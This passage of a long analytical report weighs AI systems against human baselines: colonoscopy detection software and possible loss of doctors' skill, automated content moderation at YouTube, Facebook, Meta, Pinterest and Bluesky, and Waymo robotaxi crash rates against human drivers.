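| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84) but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced.

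A selection effect mostly explains why the inexperienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their gain, with a rate of 36.3% in the last phase compared with 31.9% at the start. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to about 35.8%. Accordingly, the odds ratio, which accounts for who did each examination, is close to 1.

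### How far the two studies conflict

The Norwegian result does not rule out a decline. For experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Both the Polish and Norwegian intervals include an odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower a doctor's rate from 28% to about 24%. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap this large between the two estimates about 7% of the time, so the gap is only weak evidence of a real difference.

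The effects might also differ because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think the decline in Poland may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, both results could be right, and the Polish one would be the better guide for a clinic that keeps its software but sometimes has to work without it.

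The studies also measure different outcomes. The Polish study counts adenomas of any size, whereas the Norwegian trial excludes polyps under 5 mm and includes types other than adenomas. Many of the extra polyps found with the software are tiny, so if doctors come to rely on it mainly for those, the Norwegian trial would miss most of the harm. Consistent with this, doctors in the Polish study found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the software arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062), but advanced adenomas are too rare for this comparison alone to be reassuring.

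The fixed order of phases is a bigger problem for the inexperienced doctors. On average, their last phase came about 17 months after their first, and people learning a procedure usually improve in that time. A flat result could therefore combine ordinary improvement with some loss of skill from the software. The experienced doctors are the better test because they had less left to learn. But the software did not help them, perhaps because they paid it little attention, and a tool that doctors ignore is unlikely to weaken them. With six doctors, three of whom got better and three worse, the trial provides little evidence about doctors who do rely on the software.

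A Japanese study supports the Norwegian result. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, spent three years following a hospital that had the software in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who started out good kept improving. Unlike the Norwegians, these doctors were still using the software in other rooms, so the result counts more directly against the Polish finding. However, other improvements over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill. The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial polyps. In *Reply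 to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answer that the cancers averaged about 2 cm, too large for the software to make much difference, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it also weakens their evidence on skill, which depends on the same patients.

A modest decline while doctors are using the software is therefore still plausible, but a lasting one looks less likely. Sánchez rates the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a study design open to other explanations.

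### A clinic that sometimes works without its software

Whether a loss of unaided skill matters depends on how often doctors work unaided, which isn't necessarily rare even where the software is available. *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy* (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026) describes a Melbourne hospital that offered the software for every planned colonoscopy. Nurses recalled that two of the seven doctors always used it, four used it in at least half of their examinations, and one never did.

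Take an invented clinic that found adenomas in 30% of examinations before it bought the software and finds them in 36% with it. That is a relative gain of a fifth, close to the average in the trials. Let *g* be the gain of 6 points, *s* the share of examinations without the software, and *d* the number of points by which the unaided rate has fallen since the purchase. Then:

change in the clinic's overall rate = (1 − s) × g − s × d

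The loss, *d*, cancels the gain, *g*, when d = g × (1 − s) / s, where *s* is the share of examinations done with the software off. If that share is 10%, *d* would have to be 54 points, which is impossible because the unaided rate was only 30%. Even if doctors found nothing without the software, the clinic's overall detection rate would still rise as long as the software was off for less than a sixth of examinations. A loss of 6 points, as in Poland, cancels the gain only if the software is off for half of examinations.

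The average doesn't show, though, that some patients would have been better off if the clinic had never bought the software. If the clinic does 10,000 examinations a year, the software is off for 10% of them, and doctors' detection rate without it has fallen by 6 points, they would find adenomas in 540 more of the patients examined with the software and in 60 fewer of those examined without it.

Now suppose that the clinic kept no record from before the purchase. It compares this year's examinations with and without the software and gets the same two figures, 36% and 30%. But 30% is now the *weakened* rate, and the original rate was 30% plus whatever the doctors have lost. The formula becomes:

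change in the clinic's overall rate = (1 − s) × g − d

The loss now counts in every examination, because the software has to make up for it before it adds anything.

| Share of examinations without the software | Loss that cancels the gain if the 30% dates from before the purchase | Loss that cancels the gain if the 30% is this year's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No loss could | 6 points |
| 10% | No loss could | 5.4 points |
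| 20% | 24 points | 4.8 points |
| 50% | 6 points | 3 points |

In the right-hand column, a loss as large as the one in Poland cancels the software's benefit even if the software never fails. Doctors would have found adenomas in 36% of examinations before the clinic bought the software, the same share they find now with its help. The clinic could not tell from this year's records which column it is in.

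Both columns weight every detection equally. If the software mostly adds tiny adenomas while unaided doctors start to miss larger ones, a clinic could be worse off well before it reaches these thresholds.

### Recording unaided performance first

A clinic should therefore measure its doctors' unaided detection rate before it introduces the software. Many clinics already track detection rates, but they may need more examinations than they expect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 28% to 22%, a clinic needs about 800 unaided examinations before the introduction and another 800 after it. The Polish clinics each contributed about 200 in three months, so one of them would need about a year to collect each set. Noticing a fall of 3 points takes about 3,400 examinations in each set, which would require pooling several clinics. One doctor's rate is nearly useless for this purpose, because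 100 examinations leave a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

The clinic also has to keep measuring unaided work afterwards. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators and scheduling regular practice with the software off. If the clinic chooses the software-free days at random, the examinations on those days can both give doctors practice and measure their unaided performance. Some patients on those days will lose the benefit of the software, much as Stripe's random releases let some fraud through.

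Other changes over time can distort a comparison with earlier records, as the suspended screening programme in Poland shows, so it helps to compare with clinics that have not yet started using the software. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) describes a study that supplied the software to randomly chosen hospitals for American veterans. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection rose by 4 points at hospitals with the software and fell slightly at those without it, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The comparison hospitals did not have the software, so using it there could not have weakened their doctors' skills. The result is therefore good evidence that the software's benefit is not just due to a weakened control group, although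 the benefit is only about half the average in the earlier trials. The study does not show how doctors at the equipped hospitals perform when the software is off.

Doctors who learn colonoscopy with the software from the start have no earlier unaided rate to record. The relevant baseline is how good they would have become without it, and only a group of trainees who learn without it can show that. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials, found that trainees detect more adenomas while the software is on, but none of the trials tested them afterwards with it off.

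## Content moderation with fewer human reviewers

Clinics that buy detection software can first record how well their doctors perform without it, but YouTube and Facebook had no time to prepare in March 2020, when Covid-19 led them to send home the reviewers who decide whether posts and videos break their rules. The companies had to leave more of those decisions to software. Over the next three months, they removed far more of some kinds of content and far less of others. Their published figures don't show whether users were safer, because they mostly count the content the companies removed, while users are harmed by the content that stays up.

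### YouTube chose to remove too much

YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos for people to check, and every quarter those people find that millions of the flagged videos break no rules. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that, without enough reviewers, the company could either limit the software to as many videos as the remaining staff could check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let it remove videos unchecked, which would take down more harmless ones. YouTube chose the second option and accepted particularly low accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

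The table's figures for removals come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, those for appeals from the news site MyJoyOnline, and those for reinstatements from the Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020).

| YouTube, 2020 | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
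| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals doubled after YouTube deliberately lowered the score at which its software acts on a video, so the increase doesn't show that YouTube caught more harmful videos. The number of removals also depends on how much people upload and how much of it breaks the rules.

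Appeals are more informative. Uploaders appealed against about 3% of removals in both quarters, but their success rate doubled, so the removals had almost certainly become less accurate. The size of the decline is hard to know because nobody rechecked the other 97%. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42% of the removed videos had no views, so some uploaders probably didn't care enough to appeal. YouTube had also mostly stopped giving strikes (penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel) for videos removed without human review, which gave uploaders less reason to appeal.

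If the appealed videos were typical of all removals, wrongful removals rose from 1.4 million to 5.7 million, while correct ones rose only from 4.2 million to 5.7 million. YouTube would then have removed almost three extra harmless videos for every extra harmful one. If instead every owner of a wrongly removed video appealed, YouTube made only about 160,000 mistakes in the second quarter, and nearly all of the extra removals were correct. The true number of mistakes is probably in between, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

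YouTube could have narrowed this range cheaply by having experts watch a random sample of removed videos and count the mistakes. This is possible because a platform can keep a copy of a video it removes, whereas a payment company has to release a blocked payment to learn whether it was legitimate.

YouTube couldn't have had a full staff of reviewers that spring, so the baseline for judging its decision should be the realistic alternative of limiting the software and leaving more videos up. To compare the two, we would need to know how many people would have watched the harmful videos left up.

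### Facebook's figures moved both ways

The amount of content that Facebook and Instagram acted on rose for some types and fell for others. Actions included removing content or covering it with a warning. The table gives the figures in millions of pieces of content, from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020).

| Content acted on (millions) | October–December 2019 | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
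|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, hate speech | 5.7 | 9.6 | 22.5 |
| Facebook, terrorism | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 34.9 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Facebook, suicide and self-injury | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Instagram, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Facebook vice president Guy Rosen blamed the falls in the self-injury and child exploitation categories on the shortage of reviewers. He said the company relied heavily on people to judge this content, while software found identical or nearly identical copies of what they had already judged.

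The apparent effect of the reviewer shortage depends heavily on which quarter is used as the baseline. Facebook's actions on suicide and self-injury content fell by more than 80% between late 2019 and spring 2020, but most of that fall came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March, so the shortage can't explain most of it. Instagram provides stronger evidence that the shortage reduced actions, because its actions on this content had been rising before they dropped by 79%.

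During the pandemic, people also spent more time at home and probably posted different things, so some of these numbers would have changed even with every reviewer at work. Comparing types of content within the same quarter partly solves this problem. On Instagram, actions on hate speech quadrupled while actions on self-injury fell by four fifths, and a general rise in posting can't explain both. The shortage of reviewers is a good explanation for the fall. But Rosen attributes the rise in hate speech removals to better detection in several languages, which Facebook would presumably have developed anyway. If so, that improvement belongs in the counterfactual baseline, and the rise isn't evidence that the software worked well without people.

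YouTube's removals for child safety more than tripled in the quarter when Instagram's actions on child exploitation halved. The categories differ, since YouTube's also covers dangerous dares and challenges. But the companies also responded differently to the shortage of reviewers, so the number of removals depends partly on a company's policy on uncertain cases.

Facebook also reported that its *proactive rate* for hate speech had risen from 89% to 95%. The proactive rate is the share of the content Facebook acted on that it found before any user reported it. It leaves out hate speech that neither the software nor a user found, so a platform could have a proactive rate of 95% and still miss most of its hate speech.

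Appeals couldn't reveal Facebook's mistakes as they did YouTube's, because Facebook had largely stopped offering them. The digital rights group EFF examined the effect on posts that the company had removed as terrorist content. Instagram restored 690 posts in the first quarter, 500 of them after an appeal. In the second quarter it restored only 70, although it had removed almost as many posts as before. On Facebook, restored posts rose from 199,200 to 533,000, even though Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) found no sign that any appeals in this category had been processed. Facebook had evidently found many of its mistakes without appeals. The drop at Instagram is therefore more likely to reflect fewer corrections than fewer mistakes.

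### Counting what people see

A better measure is *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules:

prevalence = views of violating content / all views

Prevalence weights harmful content by how often people view it, so a harmful video that nobody watched adds nothing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates prevalence every day. Pinterest takes a random sample of the content people saw, and a language model labels each item according to the written policy.

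Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would contain few of them. With a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 views would contain about ten violations, and the count could easily be five or seventeen by chance. Pinterest therefore samples more heavily from widely seen content that its software rates as risky, then corrects for this with inverse probability weighting, as Stripe did for its released payments. Favoring risky content raises the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, Pinterest can typically detect a weekly change in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%.

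Prevalence is a fairer way to compare people and software because it measures the result the same way for both. Lowering the software's threshold always increases removals, but it reduces prevalence only if the extra removals include violating content that people would have seen. Faster removal also reduces prevalence, since a post that stays up for an hour usually gets fewer views than one that stays up for a week.

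Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reported that the prevalence of violent and graphic content had risen by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram in six months because of world events. A company that changed its moderation process during those months would need a concurrent control as its baseline to separate the effect of the change from the effect of those events.

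Facebook was already publishing prevalence before the pandemic, but it couldn't calculate the figures for nudity or graphic violence in spring 2020, so the best measure of the change was missing for those two categories. Rosen explained that the company had put removing harmful content ahead of measuring some of its efforts.

### What prevalence misses

Prevalence is least useful for the rarest and most serious harms. In 2020, Facebook estimated only that suicide and self-injury content made up less than 0.05% of views. If its prevalence had risen eightfold that spring, from 0.005% to 0.04%, the published estimate would not have changed. Prevalence also counts every view of violating content equally, whether the viewer was mildly upset or seriously harmed.

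Prevalence also doesn't count wrongful removals, so a platform that deleted every post would have a prevalence of zero. Meta now also publishes its *precision*, the share of removals that were correct, which was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported similar error rates, stating that about one in ten removals was wrong but that less than one in 1,000 of all posts was wrongly removed. The same mistakes can look common or rare depending on the denominator. Precision can also improve because a company removes only the most obvious violations, so it is best read alongside prevalence.

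Prevalence can change without any change in what people see. In June 2025, YouTube said that stricter rules on online gambling had slightly raised its version of the measure, because some videos it used to allow now counted as violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed an apparent rise in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to better training for the reviewers who label the samples.

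Even small labelling errors matter when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues give this formula:

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Here *r* is the share of violations that the labeller recognises, and *f* is the share of harmless items it wrongly labels as violations. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%. The measured prevalence is then 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. If a new labeller halves *f*, the measured figure falls to 0.14%, so violations appear to have fallen by a quarter even though nothing on the platform has changed.

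Meta reported that nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credited language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But in March 2026 Meta had said it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence too, and that its next reports would reflect this. The fall is about as large as the rise that better-trained reviewers had produced on Instagram. Meta may be right that people saw less nudity, but the new way of measuring could have contributed to the fall.

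Another risk is that the AI that removes posts and the AI that labels the sample make the same mistakes. A post that both wrongly classify as harmless stays online and counts as safe. Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping its labelling separate from its enforcement models and regularly checking the labels against human judgments. Meta could settle the question about nudity by also running its new labeller on the samples from late 2025.

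### Meta's claims of March 2026

Meta announced in March 2026 that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement during the next few years. It also planned to rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among them. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to switch only when the AI had consistently beaten its existing systems in all of its tests. Meta tests the AI against its most experienced reviewers but gives no sample sizes or pass marks.

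Meta says one early AI system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into revealing their login details, none of which any existing review team had caught. This baseline counts only what the teams missed, so almost any additional check would look good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20,000 attempts a day and the teams catch 12,000. The AI catches 9,000, including 5,000 that the teams missed. Meta's claim would be true, but the AI would also miss 8,000 attempts that the teams caught. Using both would stop 17,000 attempts, while replacing the teams with the AI would let 3,000 more through than the teams do now. The claim therefore supports adding AI but gives little reason to remove people. Meta also doesn't report how many harmless messages or pages the system blocked.

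The claim about sexual solicitation is a more direct comparison. Meta says its AI caught twice as much violating content as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Meta does not define a mistake, but if the rate is the share of removals that were wrong, the AI would make fewer wrongful removals in total, despite removing twice as much. Meta also does not say whether the AI and the teams judged the same posts. If the AI looked at ten times as many posts, it could catch twice as much while missing a larger share of the violations in them.

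Meta's third figure is the most useful, because it measures what people saw. After broader testing, an AI system reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%. The baseline was presumably Meta's existing enforcement, but the company doesn't say whether it ran both at the same time or compared two periods. If it compared two periods, views could have fallen because scammers chose to advertise less. The figure also leaves out honest advertisers whom the system blocked, and scammers who switched from advertisements to ordinary posts or messages.

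Meta gives no figure for violations that human reviewers caught and the AI missed in any of these systems. The last result would include the effect of such misses only if the AI replaced the old checks during the test, rather than working alongside them.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a later *Financial Times* report that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta told the newspaper that in tests since March the models had made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Those gains are much smaller than the ones for sexual solicitation, which would be expected if Meta had picked its best early results for the announcement. The AI could also do worse than people on some types of content even if it does better on average. Informants quoted in Heise's *Meta increasingly relies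 on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* suggested that Meta mainly wanted to save money for its AI investments, which the company denies.

### How good are human reviewers?

Few people have measured the process that Meta is replacing. Gizmodo describes one small test, which Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague published in January 2020. They reported 300 Facebook posts that they believed broke the company's rules, and moderators removed only about half. Some of the rest may not have broken the rules as Facebook interpreted them. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that human moderation was accurate before the pandemic.

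Human reviewers outperformed six AI models on a test of 1,500 videos in *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision*, the share of flagged videos that were violations, with *recall*, the share of violations that were flagged. People scored 0.98 and the two best models scored 0.91, but human review cost $974, compared with $28 for one of those two models. Two of the six models mistook a lawn care company's "grass dealer" video for drug content, and all six made the same mistake with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction.

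The human score is probably too high, because most of the answers counted as correct were the reviewers' own labels. A senior colleague checked and corrected only a sample of them, so an AI that correctly disagreed with an unchecked label would be marked wrong. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Pinterest used a fairer method, scoring both people and AI against labels set by policy experts. Dobi and colleagues report how far each labeller's F1 score was above or below that of a single trained reviewer on two unnamed policies.

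| Labeller | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, majority vote | +3.4 points | +2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Three AI answers, majority vote | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −4.1 |

The conclusion depends on both the model and the human baseline. Gemini, for example, beat one reviewer but not three. A platform that usually has one person check each post should compare the AI with one person. For decisions with serious consequences, such as closing someone's account, three reviewers may be the best practicable alternative.

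F1 scores also depend on how common violations are in the test. On policy A, Gemini found 4.0 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer, but it wrongly flagged 3.3 points more of the harmless posts. If those differences held across a million ordinary posts, 1,000 of which broke the rules, Gemini would find 40 more violations than the reviewer and wrongly flag about 33,000 more harmless posts. The actual increase in wrong flags would be much smaller, because wrongly flagged posts were usually borderline, according to Pinterest's experts, and most ordinary posts are not. Still, a good score on a test set doesn't guarantee good results in ordinary use, as American clinics learned with their older mammography software.

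Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, avoided this problem by including 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers read every post, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe. Bluesky's own system, which combines software and human moderators, had found only 12% of these, though it flagged no harmless posts. Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67%, but 45% of its flags were wrong. Gemini's F1 score was 0.60, and Bluesky's was 0.22.

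At those rates, Gemini would find about 15 more violations than Bluesky's system in every 1,000 posts, and would flag about 15 harmless ones. It is the better choice if missing a violation is worse than flagging a harmless post. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found slightly fewer violations than Gemini and flagged more than twice as many harmless posts, so the case for it is weaker. These figures are rough because the random sample contained fewer than 30 violations. Gemini's true recall could easily be anywhere from about half to four fifths.

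The result also doesn't show that AI has better judgment than human moderators. The models read every post in the test, while Bluesky's moderators may never have seen most of the posts their system missed. Bluesky's low recall could therefore come from having too few moderators rather than from moderators making mistakes. On a separate set of posts that Bluesky had already flagged, where a person or an automated system had made a decision, the models' F1 score was 0.92 and Bluesky's was 0.91. A third set contained only posts that Bluesky had *not* flagged, so its system could only score zero there.

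Prompting the models with detailed rules and exceptions, instead of just the names and descriptions of the banned categories, roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and improved their F1 scores by up to 25%. A platform that tested a model with a short prompt could wrongly conclude that it was much worse than human reviewers.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, but it has no similar requirement for human moderators. A regulator can therefore learn how often the software is wrong, but not whether people would have made fewer errors.

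### Harm to the moderators

Automation changes how much disturbing material moderators see, as well as how accurate moderation is. Human moderators spend their working days looking at violence, abuse and self-harm. EFF notes that most companies rely on workers from the global South, usually in insecure jobs and without adequate protection from the traumatic effects. A comparison that counts only harm to users leaves out this harm to moderators, and so underrates any system that spares people from seeing such material.

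How much harm AI prevents among moderators depends on which posts it takes over. Meta says it will give the AI repetitive reviews of graphic content, which should help. If a company automated the easy cases and left people with the disturbing ones, each remaining moderator could have a worse job. An evaluation could record how many hours people spend on graphic material under each process, and how many of them become ill.

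Some of the harm also comes from how companies employ moderators. Secure contracts, shorter shifts on graphic material and good psychological care would reduce it without any new AI, though they would cost money, as AI does. If a company compares its AI with the way it used to treat its moderators, the AI gets credit for ending harm that the company could have reduced anyway.

Keeping reviewers at home in spring 2020 protected them from Covid-19 but may have shifted some of the harm to users. Instagram acted on a million fewer pieces of suicide and self-injury content that quarter than in the previous one. Some content that it would otherwise have acted on probably stayed online, where vulnerable people could see it. The amount is unknown because the prevalence figure for this category was only an upper limit.

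### Users who change their wording

People also change how they write to get past moderation software. Users on TikTok and elsewhere write "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", and replace other banned words with emoji or deliberate misspellings. This is a form of displacement, in which the same message moves to different words. Some of these users are selling drugs or promoting self-harm, but others want to discuss a friend's suicide without losing their post. The old filters can therefore burden honest users in ways that counts of wrongful removals don't include.

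If software misses new code words, removals fall, which can make it look as if fewer posts break the rules. The proactive rate may not fall, because it leaves out posts that nobody finds. Prevalence estimates will show the problem only if the people labeling the sample understand the code words.

Meta argues that its newer AI can follow changing slang, code words and emoji, including those used in drug sales. This is plausible, because a language model can use the rest of a post to work out what an unfamiliar word means, while a list of banned words can't. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues instead that such models can judge posts only by past language. This seems too strong, because a company can add new slang to the model's instructions. But somebody has to notice the slang first, and moderators who belong to a community may recognise it sooner than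 a company that relies mainly on its software's flags.

None of these comparisons is conclusive, because people wrote the test posts under the old moderation systems. Majumdar and colleagues collected theirs in 2025, when Bluesky users had no reason to try to fool Gemini 3.5. To find out how well a model detects posts written to evade it, a platform would have to keep testing it after users had learned what it removes, using new posts labeled by people who know the current slang.

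## Robotaxis and the human driver benchmark

Governments have counted human drivers' crashes for decades, whereas social media companies seldom measured how accurate their human reviewers were. That should make robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody at the wheel, easier to judge. But people leave many of their crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies have to report almost all of theirs. After researchers correct for this difference, cars run by the robotaxi company Waymo have far fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities. The data can't yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

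### Counting the same crashes

The basic measure is a rate:

crashes per million miles = vehicles involved in crashes / miles driven × 1,000,000

The formula counts vehicles because a robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes. On its safety website, Waymo notes that American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the first figure makes the fleet look almost 80% more dangerous, relative to human drivers, than it is.

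The robotaxi and human figures also have to use the same definition of a crash. From 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required robotaxi companies to report any crash that damaged property, however slightly. In about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Few people would call the police about such a bump. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers, so a fall in reported minor crashes after that date wouldn't show that the cars had become safer.

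In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, show how much the definition matters. By October 2023, Waymo's driverless cars had been in 29 reportable crashes over 1.76 million miles in San Francisco, not counting those in which the Waymo car was parked.

| Comparison for San Francisco | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate |
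|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 Waymo crashes against police-reported human crashes nationwide | 16.5 | 4.10 | 4 times as high |
| Police-reported crashes only, humans nationwide | 1.7 | 4.10 | 58% lower |
| Police-reported crashes only, humans in San Francisco | 1.7 | 5.86 | 71% lower |

Kusano and colleagues criticise an earlier study for making the comparison in the first row. Most of the change comes from the definition, and the choice of city adds a little more. But only three of the 29 crashes had a police report, so the 71% reduction is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% lower to 95% lower.

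### Crashes that nobody reports

Police don't hear about every human crash that meets the definition. The standard American estimate is that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported, along with 32% of crashes with injuries. Researchers correct for this by dividing the recorded rate by the share that people do report:

estimated rate = recorded rate / (1 − share unreported)

This correction multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.5. In Kusano and colleagues' data, it raised the human rate in Waymo's cities from 1.92 to 2.80 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 0.41, which is 78% lower than the human rate before the correction and 85% lower after it. The published version of the paper put Waymo's advantage at 80%, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

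For minor crashes, the correction for underreporting can decide whether robotaxis look safer than human drivers. If 60% of crashes go unreported, the recorded rate has to be multiplied by 2.5. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) estimates that 77% of minor rear-end crashes go unreported, which would mean multiplying by 4.3. Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 57% higher than the human rate from corrected police records, but 70% lower than the rate from a study that had put cameras and sensors in ride-hailing drivers' cars. The second benchmark is probably too high, because it seems to include events such as hitting a kerb without damage. Kusano and colleagues sensibly concluded that nobody could yet say whether Waymo or human drivers have fewer minor crashes, and Waymo now concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments.

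### The same city, the same streets

Crash rates differ greatly between places, so researchers compare robotaxis with human drivers in the areas where the robotaxis drive. They also leave out freeway crashes, because Waymo's driverless cars weren't using freeways during these studies.

Even within one city, a human benchmark has to account for where the robotaxi drives, because crash rates can be higher in busy areas. In a made-up example, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their average is 3. A robotaxi that does three quarters of its driving downtown has 4 crashes per million miles. That is a third more than the human average, but 20% less than the 5 that human drivers would have had if they had split their driving the same way. Waymo makes this adjustment by weighting each area's human crash rate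 by the miles Waymo drives there.

The comparison can't account for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and robotaxis work at all hours, so this may make Waymo look worse than it is. Weather may make Waymo look better than it is, since its early service avoided heavy rain and thick fog.

### Reading every crash report

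A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, avoided estimating how many crashes people fail to report. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024. For each crash, they asked whether "a reasonable person [would] have reported this incident to police" if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't carry a well-known company's name. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

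Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

The weak point is the judgment of the three researchers, who excluded 308 other crashes of driverless Waymo cars as too minor. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they were wrong about 139 of those, or 45%, which seems unlikely. Their judgments also fitted the other information in the files, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and 16% of the rest.

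Their result for San Francisco was much less favourable to Waymo, with a crash rate only 35% below the human benchmark. But that benchmark covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Human drivers had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles in the larger area, compared with 5.86 in Kusano and colleagues' figures for the city. The same Waymo crash rate would be about 73% below the city figure.

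The IIHS study is more independent than Waymo's own, but it relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the descriptions, and Waymo's website lists an IIHS executive among its research partners. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but readers can't tell from a company's mix whether it crashes too often.

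### Waymo's results to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares them with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, using police records. It corrects only the any-injury figure for unreported crashes. The approximate intervals below come from Waymo's counts and account only for chance.

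| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes / number expected | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 / 1,024 | 82% (79–85) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 / 437 | 82% (77–85) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 / 58 | 95% (85–99) |

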